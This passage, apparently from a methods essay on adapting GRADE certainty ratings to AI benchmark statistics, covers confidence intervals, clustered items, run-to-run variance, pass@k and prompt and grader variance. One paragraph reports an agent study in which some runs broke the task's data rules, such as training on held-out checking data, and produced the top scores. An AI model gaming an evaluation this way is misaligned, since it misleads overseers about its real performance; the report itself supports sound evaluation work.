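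Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then updates on the results. Their main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian interval because it also drew the true success rates from a uniform distribution. When they simulated models that were mostly very good or very bad, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual formula. A third method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

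*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the usual formula for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands but decline to give a safe minimum. The Wilson interval takes no more effort and performs no worse on large sets, so a rater can use it every time without deciding whether a set is large enough.

### When the model never succeeds

Suppose a model attempts 30 tasks and fails them all. If its true success rate were r, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be (1 − r)³⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

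r = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

A model that fails all 30 tasks could therefore still have a true success rate of nearly 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, here 10%. The rating for the claim "the model succeeds at fewer than 5% of such tasks" would drop one level, even though the model never succeeded in the test.

To bound the rate below 1% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 299 attempts with no successes, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. A bound of 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. If one attempt succeeds, the 1% bound takes 473 attempts. The argument in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that feasible benchmarks can't rule out rare harms is based on this arithmetic.

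These figures are one-sided 95% bounds, which put the whole 5% chance of error on one side. GRADE uses two-sided intervals, with 2.5% on each side. With a two-sided interval, 30 failures give a bound of 11.6%, and a bound of 1% requires 368 failures. Either convention is defensible, but two raters who use different ones will sometimes reach different ratings, so they should choose one before they see the results.

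The trials also have to be independent. If an evaluator runs the same 30 tasks ten times each and every run fails, the 300 failures still cover only 30 tasks and provide little evidence about untested tasks.

Zeng and colleagues advise restraint in rating down when the baseline risk is very low. Differences between the rates of rare events are small in absolute terms even when the ratio between them is very uncertain. For example, if one chatbot gives 2 dangerous answers in 10,000 and another gives 4, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 fewer to 7 more per 10,000. With an MID of 10 per 10,000, a rater would not rate down the claim that the two differ little. A company that handles millions of requests a day might consider a much smaller difference important, and a rater would then rate down by one or two levels for the same interval.

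### Items that share a source

The formulas so far treat every item as a separate draw. Many evaluations include groups of items from the same source, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get most of them wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for items that rise and fall together:

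SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items from the same source. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correction made the standard error about 3 times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. DROP's questions therefore give about as much precision as 1,030 unrelated ones. The standard error was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, where 250 mathematics questions each appear in several languages, and only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

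Before a test, an evaluator can use the design effect to estimate how much precision will be lost when items share a source. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective number. Suppose the 60 disguised requests were ten ideas, each worded in six ways, with a correlation of 0.3. The design effect would be 2.5 and the effective number 24. Using 24 in the Wilson formula widens the interval from 12–32% to about 9–40%, so a claim of "fewer than 35%" that previously needed no deduction would lose a level.

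The effect can be much stronger. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school mathematics problems generated by changing the details in templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to the next. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary confidence interval was about equally wide in both cases, and with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

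Clustered methods also fail when there are few sources, because they use those sources to estimate how much sources differ. Resampling whole templates gave 85% coverage with 10 templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, resampling whole projects gave 53% coverage when a test had 40 tasks from two projects. When all 40 tasks came from one project, the intervals never contained the true score.

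Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from other results on the same kind of items and use it to widen the ordinary interval. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for average success on a single attempt. For the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage was still as low as 76%, so the remedy can't yet support claims about what a persistent attacker could achieve. Raters who can't find an estimate of ρ can at least calculate the interval twice, once with the number of items and once with the number of sources. If the threshold lies outside both intervals, the clustering doesn't affect the rating.

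### Two systems on the same items

Comparisons can gain precision from the way the items are used. If two models attempt the same items, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across items. Without pairing, the last term disappears.

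In the table's classifier comparison, the rating can depend on whether both classifiers faced the same requests. The new classifier let through 12 of 60 requests and the old one 18 of 60. With separate sets of requests, the interval for the improvement runs from 5.4 points worse to 25.4 points better. If the MID is 5 points, this interval includes an important deterioration, so the claim of an important improvement loses two levels. If both classifiers faced the same requests and r was 0.5, the interval would run from about 1 point worse to 21 points better. It would no longer include an important deterioration, so the claim would lose only one level.

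Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works through a well-known case. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. For two typical models that solve about half of them, the smallest difference that counts as statistically significant depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
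| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired and averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging helps because it removes the variance between runs. Together, the two methods improve precision as much as adding many more problems would. Cutting a standard error to a third by adding problems would take nine times as many, or nearly 1,500.

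A paired comparison requires results for each item, which evaluators often don't publish. Wang offers a rule of thumb based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models: on most evaluations with one answer per item, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. A rater who knows only the two scores and the number of items can use this rule to approximate a paired interval, though it's safer to check that the rating doesn't depend on the approximation. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the usual paired formula gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few items.

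### Large effects in small samples

Under GRADE, raters consider sample size only when the confidence interval crosses no threshold but the effect is implausibly large. Guyatt and colleagues count a relative risk reduction of more than 40%, or possibly 30%, as implausibly large. Effects of that size are unusual in randomised trials, and attempts to replicate early reports of them often fail.

The reviewers then calculate the optimal information size, which is the number of participants a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect, usually a relative reduction of 20% or 25%, at the 5% significance level. If all the trials together had fewer participants, they take off one level. They consider taking off two if the upper end of the confidence interval is at least three times the lower end for a relative risk, or 2.5 times for an odds ratio. For outcomes on a continuous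 scale, such as pain scores, a total of 800 participants is usually enough to avoid a deduction. Zeng and colleagues consider taking off two levels if the sample is smaller than 30–50% of the optimal size.

The same calculation works for a comparison of two models. With true success rates p₁ and p₂ and separate items for each model, the number of items per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

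Distinguishing a model that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time requires n = 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385 items. A slightly different version of the formula, common in online calculators, gives 388, so about 390 is a fair estimate. If both models attempt the same items and their results have a correlation of 0.5, about 190 items are enough.

These numbers are higher than Wang's example might suggest because 11 points is the smallest *observed* gap on HumanEval that reaches significance. If the true gap were 11 points, the observed gap would fall below that threshold by chance about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires a true gap of about 15 points.

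In the last row of the table, a safeguard cut successful attacks from 15 of 20 to 3 of 20, a relative reduction of 80%. Detecting a modest 25% reduction from the same starting rate would take 97 attacks per group. The interval for the relative risk runs from 0.07 to 0.58, so its upper end is more than eight times its lower end. Applied literally, GRADE's rule would therefore lower the rating by two levels, even though the interval for the improvement, 35 to 85 percentage points, looks decisive.

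That seems too harsh as a general rule for AI. Large effects are suspect under GRADE because most drugs have small ones. A filter that stops most of the attacks it was designed to stop is much less surprising than a drug that prevents 80% of deaths. Suspicion makes more sense when someone has chosen which result to report. Messing (2026) recounts in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that Meta tested 27 private model variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and published only the best. The best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, and luck has a larger effect in small samples.

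A reasonable adaptation is to apply the optimal information size to comparative claims when the evaluator chose the result from several, or when earlier evidence makes an effect as large as the reported one unlikely. Raters should leave it out for a plain success rate, because there is no effect that could be implausibly large and the confidence interval already reflects the number of items.

### Scores without an interval

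Many evaluation results are reported without a confidence interval. Messing surveyed how ten widely used benchmarks report uncertainty. Four of them (AlpacaEval, HELM, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard) report a standard error or interval that accounts for the sampling of items. AILuminate's technical paper describes how to calculate bounds, but the public leaderboard shows only grades. The other five, including MMLU, SWE-bench and ARC-AGI, report no uncertainty.

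Some of these have few items. The private test sets for ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning puzzles, contain 100 to 120 tasks per version. A score of 50% on 120 tasks has a Wilson interval from 41% to 59%. MT-Bench, which tests conversation, has 80 questions, and its makers later found that only 22.6% of model pairs had intervals that didn't overlap. On Arena-Hard, with 500 questions, the figure was 87.4%. (Arena-Hard's questions are also more challenging, so the larger number is not the only reason.)

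A missing interval is a flaw in the report, and a rater shouldn't take off a level for the omission itself if the score and item count are available. Multiplying the two gives the number of successes, and the Wilson formula does the rest. The rebuilt interval can err in either direction:

- It is too wide if items earn partial credit or if each item's score is an average over several runs. Scores between 0 and 1 vary less than scores of exactly 0 or 1 with the same average.
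- It is too narrow if items share sources, or if the rater counts every run as a separate item.
- In both cases it leaves out the effects of the prompt and the grader.

In *evalci*, a paper on a software library of the same name, Chandrahas (2026) rebuilt results this way for nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. The scores, from a table Meta published with its Llama 3 models, ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Comparing every pair of the nine models takes 36 comparisons, and some will look significant by luck, so Chandrahas applied a correction that requires stronger evidence from each. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were no longer significant.

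Whether those gaps deserve a deduction depends on the claim. By the unpaired formula, the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o has an ordinary 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.5 points. That interval excludes zero, so a rater would not rate down if the only claim is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats GPT-4o. If the claim is that the whole ranking is correct, the rater would use the corrected result and rate the claim down one level. The analysis is also cautious. The models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison would probably be more precise, but their results on each question were not public.

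If the item count is missing too, a rater can look for it in the benchmark's documentation, though the evaluator may have used only part of the set. The rater can also sometimes work out a minimum from the score. A result of 23.3% requires at least 30 items if each is scored pass or fail once, because no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to 23.3%. Seven passes out of 30 give a confidence interval from 12% to 41%, and more items would make it narrower. If the threshold lies outside that interval, the rater doesn't need the exact count.

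Another way is to calculate how many items the claim would need. For an observed score s and a threshold T, the Wilson interval excludes the threshold if

n > 3.84 × T(1 − T) / (s − T)²

If the score is 20%, it takes 24 items to support the claim "fewer than 40%" and 289 to support "fewer than 25%". The rater can then judge whether the evaluation was that large. Most raters would accept that a published benchmark had at least 24 items, but few would assume 289 without evidence. If the rater still doubts that the evaluation was large enough, the proposed rule is to take off one level and write "item count not reported" as the reason. The evaluator can reverse the deduction by publishing the count. When a report says only that a model "never succeeded" and gives no count, the rater cannot put a bound on the true rate, and a claim that the rate is low should lose three levels.

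Evaluators who use this formula to plan a test should allow for chance variation in the score. If the true rate is 20%, the observed score will often be higher. To have an 80% chance that the interval excludes 25%, the institute would need about 560 disguised requests instead of 60.

Raters could skip most of this reconstruction if papers reported more detail. Miller suggests giving the number of questions beside every score and the standard error in parentheses below the score, plus the number of clusters when questions share a source. For comparisons, Miller recommends reporting the difference between the models on the same questions, the standard error of that difference and the correlation between the models' scores. With those figures, a rater can calculate an interval for any of the claims above and check it against any threshold.

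## Variation between repeated runs of the same evaluation

A model that solves 12 of 60 tasks in one run may solve 10 or 15 in the next, even with the same prompt, scaffold and grader. Evaluators can measure this variation by repeating the test, which is usually easier than writing new tasks. The extra runs can make a claim about the model's performance on those 60 tasks more certain, but they help less with a claim about its performance on other tasks.

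### Why identical settings give different scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the temperature setting is above zero, the software picks among them partly at random. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, which in theory makes every run identical.

In practice, runs still differ even at temperature zero. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes the variation to this rounding, to changes in the number of requests a busy server processes together, and to the order in which the hardware schedules its work. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can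 change which one the model selects.

Models that use tools also depend on websites and services that change from one run to the next. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, counted any attempt that exceeded 120 seconds as a failure, so a slow server could turn a pass into a fail. The model itself may change too. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, fixed the model names and software versions but could not control which build of a model the host served.

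Small differences grow over a long task because every token influences the ones after it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compared pairs of runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and found that the runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one pair, a model at temperature zero wrote the same first 93 tokens in both runs about a fault in Django, a web framework. At the 94th token, it proposed searching for a particular class in one run and checking the source code in the other. In the first run, it then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

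Temperature zero delayed the divergence but did not stabilise the scores. Bjarnason and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold at temperature zero and at the temperature each model's developers suggest. The standard deviation between runs was higher at temperature zero in four combinations and the same in the other two. Ten runs per setting give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance. Temperature zero also cut DeepSWE-preview's score on one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who chooses temperature zero to get a stable score may therefore understate what the model can do without making the score more stable.

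### What more runs can and cannot fix

The law of total variance links the item variance B and the run variance W. For one pass-or-fail attempt at a randomly drawn item,

total variance = B + W = p(1 − p)

where p is the average success rate. More runs reduce only the part that comes from W, since the standard error for a claim about all similar items is √(B/n + W/(nk)) with n items and k runs on each.

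Suppose a model attempts 50 tasks and solves half of them on average, with an item variance of 0.15 and a run variance of 0.10. The table gives the standard error in percentage points.

| Runs per task | Claim about all similar tasks | Claim about these 50 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 5.5 | 0 |

If the score on 50 tasks is 50% and the claim is "fewer than 60% of such tasks", the 95% interval runs from 36% to 64% with one run and from 39% to 61% with ten. Even with unlimited runs, the interval would just include 60%, so the claim loses a level for imprecision. If the claim covers only these 50 tasks, the interval with ten runs is 47% to 53%, and the claim needs no deduction.

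Mustahsan and colleagues ran several models 64 times on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of combining information from multiple documents. GPT-5 with web search answered 77% correctly, but even with 3,200 attempts the interval ran from 69% to 86%. Treating the attempts as independent would have given an interval of about 76% to 79%, which is far too narrow for a claim about similar questions.

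An evaluator with a fixed budget should spread it over as many items as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that when item variance is five times run variance, 400 attempts spread over 100 items give a standard error 68% lower than 400 attempts spread over 10 items. Repeating runs on the same items is a better use of the budget only when the evaluator has no more items to add.

Stable scores across repeated runs do not show that different test scenarios would give the same results, but people sometimes take them as evidence that a small test is adequate. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark for coding assistants with 16 scenarios and suggest that low variation between runs shows the set to be stable. The low variation supports one of their uses, checking every night whether their own product has got worse on those scenarios, but it does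 not show that another 16 scenarios would rank the assistants in the same order. Wang finds the same error in a published benchmark whose confidence intervals reflect only the variation between runs.

### Measuring item variance and run variance

Estimating B and W separately takes at least two runs per item. For an item with c successes in k runs, the estimated run variance is c(k − c)/(k(k − 1)). The average of these variances over all items estimates W. The variance of the items' average scores, minus W/k, estimates B. Subtracting W/k removes the variance that run noise adds to the items' averages.

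A cruder way to estimate run variance is to repeat the whole test a few times and take the variance of the final scores. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions and found that this estimate had about 500 times the variance of one based on the results for each question. Readers therefore can't estimate run variance well when evaluators publish only final scores.

Some reports combine B and W into the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which psychologists and medical researchers use to judge how well a measurement repeats:

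ICC = B/(B + W)

The ICC is 0.6 in the example with 50 tasks. A rater can use it to see how much repeating the evaluation could help, because unlimited runs would reduce the standard error to √ICC times its single-run value. On GAIA, a test of tasks that need web browsing and other tools, Mustahsan and colleagues ran each of 165 questions 64 times and found ICCs between 0.30 and 0.77. Unlimited runs would therefore reduce the standard error by 45% at the lowest ICC but only 12% at the highest.

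The coefficient is a poor guide to how noisy a score is, though. GPT-4o with web search had the lowest value, 0.30, on GAIA's hardest questions. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that single-run results there are essentially unreliable, but their figures imply a run variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o, less than half of GPT-5's 0.09 on the same questions. GPT-4o's coefficient is low mainly because it answered only 6.6% correctly, so its success rates hardly differed between questions. The estimated coefficient also depends on the number of runs, falling from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64, probably because the published formula doesn't subtract W/k. Raters should put B and W into the standard error formula and not lower a rating because the coefficient is low.

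### How many runs a comparison needs

Scores vary enough between runs to produce many of the improvements that developers report. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models with two scaffolds at two temperatures, ten times each on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. In each of the twelve settings, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. An improvement of two or three points from one single-run score to the next may therefore be due to chance alone.

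The number of runs each system needs depends on the standard deviation between runs, σ, and the true difference between the systems, Δ. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level,

k = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

When σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Smaller tests need more runs because σ, which equals √(W/n), increases as the number of tasks n falls. In the 50-task example, σ is 4.5 points, so detecting even a 5-point gain takes 13 runs of each system.

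These counts apply to differences on the same fixed tasks. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks with one of the scaffolds, and the score's standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a run variance of about 0.11, roughly half the total. Ten runs would lower the standard error of that score only from 2.1 to 1.6 points for a claim about all similar tasks. The true error is probably larger, since the 500 tasks come from 12 software projects.

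Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison of two similar models. Wang compared two training checkpoints of a model on SWE-bench Verified and found that variation between runs contributed about six times as much to the standard error as variation between tasks. Averaging 36 runs per task would have cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single task in far more depth. They gave an agent a working program that predicts late flights and asked it to improve the program. They scored the result on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, and the starting program scored 0.7148. They tested six pairings of scaffold and model, 52 times each, with the data, prompt and computing budget fixed. The standard deviation within a typical pairing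 was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the averages of the best and worst pairings.

With so much variation, a few runs are not enough to rank the pairings. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings that used the same model on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. They estimate that telling two scaffolds apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. Switching to a larger model had a clearer effect, an average gain of 0.0091, but the smaller model still came out ahead in 28% of comparisons between single runs.

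Some of the variation came from rule-breaking rather than random error. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for checking the program, and those runs included the seven highest scores. A developer who reports the best of many runs is therefore likely to report one in which the agent cheated. Raters should remove such runs before estimating run variance and consider them under risk of bias.

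Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also show the limits of repeating one task. Their main test used only flights from 2006. On a million flights from 2007, the same programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting program. The 52 runs gave a precise measure of performance on the 2006 flights, but more runs on those flights would not have revealed this drop.

### Which rating run variance affects

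Variation between runs belongs under imprecision because it averages out as the evaluator adds runs. GRADE has no rule for it, and one is seldom needed in medicine. As Wang points out, doctors cannot undo a treatment and repeat it to get an independent result, so a trial usually cannot separate this variation from differences between patients.

Raters can account for run variance through the confidence interval instead of rating down for it separately. If an evaluation has one run per item and the claim covers all similar items, the ordinary interval already includes run variance, because the variance it uses, p(1 − p), is the sum of item variance and run variance. Rating down again because "the model was run only once" would count the same uncertainty twice. If each item has several runs, raters should average them and calculate the standard error from the item averages.

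The ordinary interval from a single run is too wide for a claim about fixed items, but the rater can use it as a cautious limit. If the threshold lies outside that interval, the claim needs no deduction. Otherwise, a few more runs may settle the question.

Two published scores for the same model on the same items can look like inconsistency. Before rating down for it, the rater should check how far apart two single-run scores could be by chance. In 95% of cases the difference will be less than

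1.96 × √(2W/n)

With 50 tasks and a run variance of 0.10, the limit for a difference due to chance is 12 percentage points. Reports of 44% and 54% are therefore compatible, and the rater should pool them. With 500 tasks the limit is about 4 points, so the same two reports would suggest a real change, such as a different version of the model on the host's servers. Reports are possibly inconsistent only if they differ by more than the limit.

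### When the claim is about reliability

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that consistency between runs is worth measuring for its own sake, and objects that NIST's draft guidance treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks, but one always fails the same 30% while the other fails on different tasks each time. Only the first agent's operator knows which tasks to give to people instead.

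When a claim is about an agent's reliability, variation between runs is part of what the evaluation measures, so it should affect the estimate. More runs make the rater more certain that an erratic agent is erratic. Lowering the certainty rating because the agent's results vary would mistake the agent's unreliability for a flaw in the measurement.

Two measures express how an agent performs over several attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is called pass^k. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate both from m runs on each item, c of them successful:

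pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the final figures are averages over all items. If the model solves an item on 7 of 10 runs, there are 120 ways to choose three of the 10 runs. All three succeed in 35 of them, so pass^3 is 29%. All three fail in only one, so pass@3 is 99%.

Both measures require results for each item, because they cannot be calculated from the average score alone. The first two rows of the table are results from Bjarnason and colleagues, and the last is a calculation for a hypothetical agent with the same chance of success on every task.

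| Agent | All five attempts succeed | One attempt | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral 2 with the nano-agent scaffold | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |
| Imaginary agent, 34.4% on every task | 0.5% | 34.4% | 87.9% |

The choice of measure can determine whether a result supports or contradicts a claim. One example is the claim that DeepSWE-preview solves fewer than 45% of such tasks. With one attempt per task, it scores 34.4%, which supports the claim. With five attempts, it scores 52.9%, with an interval from about 49% to 57% (treating the tasks as unrelated), which contradicts it. Neither result needs a deduction for imprecision, because each interval lies entirely on one side of 45%.

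Pass@k is usually the right metric for claims about misuse, but it assumes that the attacker can tell which attempt worked. This is easier to tell for an exploit meant to open a system than for a written plan. Pass^k is the right metric for claims about dependable service. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work. The same agent may be unacceptable where its output takes effect without a check.

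Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to altered conditions, predictability and safety. Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and safety concerns how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. Their measure of whether outcomes repeat is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

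where p̂ is the share of runs on a task that succeed. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every task therefore gets a perfect score, so the measure cannot replace pass^k in a claim about dependable service. It is still useful to a rater when a report omits the results of individual runs. If the average is C over k runs per task, the run variance is about (1 − C)/4 × k/(k − 1).

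They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in GAIA and on each of 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. (The Princeton comment describes an earlier stage of this work, with 14 models.) Outcome consistency remained low for all the models. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose a great deal. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Raters therefore can't assume that a model with a higher average score is also more dependable. The evidence covers only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and 26 tasks are few for a claim about customer service in general.

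Models show the same gap between average scores and reliability on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

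Much of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent attempts that each succeed 97% of the time will all succeed only 89% of the time. The 86% also mixes variation from rewording a question with variation from repeating an identical one. The questions were unusual too, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. A rater who used the 86% to support a claim about easy questions in general would need to consider a deduction for indirectness, even if many more runs had made the figure precise.

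## Variation from prompts, graders and elicitation effort

Repeating a run leaves the prompt, scaffold and grader unchanged. Another evaluator might reasonably have chosen different ones and got a different score from the same model on the same items. The variation in scores across such choices is the configuration variance, and adding runs or items neither reveals nor reduces it.

### Why more items do not help

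Suppose a prompt can be worded in many equally reasonable ways. Averaged over all of them, a model solves 20% of tasks, but its success rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. An evaluator picks one wording and calculates a 95% confidence interval that accounts only for variation between tasks. The table shows the standard errors in percentage points and how often the interval would contain the 20% average.

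| Items | Standard error from items alone | Standard error including the choice of wording | How often the interval is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 88% |
| 600 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 54% |
| 6,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 20% |

With 6,000 items the interval is very narrow, but it is centred on the success rate for one prompt wording, which is rarely close to the average over all wordings. The largest test therefore produces the interval that looks most precise but most often misses that average.

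Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The experiment used AI models as graders in place of the voters. With one grader and one prompt, the usual 95% intervals were about right for samples of 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches, only 78% of the intervals contained the average result over three graders and five prompts.

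### Measuring each source of variation

Messing calls the remedy Total Evaluation Error. The evaluator first runs a pilot that tests every item several times with each combination of prompt, grader and temperature. A pilot with 30 items, three prompts, one grader, one temperature and five runs needs about 450 calls to a model.

A regression model then splits the variance among these choices and their interactions. For example, one grader may be stricter than another on every item, which is a grader effect. Two graders may also be equally strict but fail different answers, which is an interaction between items and graders.

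The last step projects the error of designs that nobody has run yet. With n items, v prompts, m graders and k runs, and leaving out the terms for temperature, the variance of the average score is

σ²(item)/n + σ²(prompt)/v + σ²(grader)/m + σ²(item×prompt)/(nv) + σ²(item×grader)/(nm) + σ²(prompt×grader)/(vm) + σ²(other)/(nvm) + σ²(run)/(nvmk)

The terms for prompts, graders and their interaction do not contain n, the number of items, so adding items does not change them.

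Messing applied the method to 141 answers that four chatbots gave to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Three AI models graded each answer as safe or unsafe. General differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, their disagreements over particular answers for 16.7%, and their different reactions to the wording of the grading prompt for 12.4%. The wording itself accounted for less than 0.5%. About 94% of the answers were plainly safe. For the rest, the graders disagreed mostly about whether the chatbot had refused firmly enough.

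These shares imply that even unlimited items would have lowered the standard error by at most about a quarter. Using three prompts and three graders instead of one of each would cut it by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three graders and eight runs would raise the cost to 120 times the original and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

On this test and on one about political ideology, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than the full one. An underestimate that large can change a rating. If a chatbot gives 60 unsafe answers out of 1,000, the usual interval is 4.5% to 7.5%, so the claim "fewer than 8% are unsafe" loses no levels for imprecision. If the usual standard error is 53% too small, the correct interval is about 3% to 9%, which includes 8%, so the claim loses one level.

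Using better graders may not resolve disagreement between them. Messing had nine models grade 24 of the safety items, in three groups of three. Disagreement over particular items made up 61% of the variance among the most capable commercial models, compared with 28% among open-weight models and 24% in a mixed group. The sample is small, but it does not support the idea that graders disagree because some of them are weak.

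Disagreement among AI graders is a useful warning that their verdicts may not match human judgment. In a test on propaganda with 50 chatbot answers and nine human raters, AI graders matched the human majority on every answer where their verdicts varied little, but on only 55% of those where they varied most. Evaluators with limited time for human checks could start with the answers on which the graders disagree.

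The method measures how much graders differ, so it misses mistakes that all of them share. A rater should consider those mistakes under risk of bias. The method's interval also includes the uncertainty from replacing the graders with others, so it is too wide for a claim about the verdicts of one fixed panel, such as "this chatbot earns a Good from AILuminate's own grader".

### Why studies disagree about prompts

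Messing attributes 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, to the prompt. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than half of the variance on MMLU to changes in the prompt. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams changed different things and calculated shares of different quantities.

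Messing reworded the instructions. Romanou and colleagues also added typos, stray spaces, quotation marks and irrelevant context, while keeping the correct answer the same. They tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop that each type of change caused. Typos and similar damage to words lowered scores by 6% to 9%. Paraphrases lowered them by about 1% or less for every model except GPT-5, which lost 5.7% at its minimum reasoning setting. The largest average drop, about 21%, came from adding characters such as quotation marks and line breaks around the prompts of a small Llama model.

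Typos nearly always lower a score, so prompts with typos are not a random sample of equally good prompts. Whether typos matter depends on the claim the test is meant to support. A test with clean prompts gives only indirect evidence about how well a chatbot serves hurried members of the public, but more direct evidence about what a skilled attacker could achieve, because an attacker can take care over spelling.

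The shares also differ because Romanou and colleagues analyse single answers, while Messing analyses the average score. When a prompt changes, a model gets some questions wrong that it had answered correctly, and others right that it had missed. *The Wording Effect* (2026) therefore counts these losses and gains separately. Many of them cancel out in the average score. Suppose a model answers half of 1,000 questions correctly, and half of the variance in its single answers comes from the prompt. If the prompt affects each question independently, it adds a standard error of only 1.1 percentage points to the score. *Brittlebench* also uses one run per prompt, so its share for prompts includes run variance and is an upper limit.

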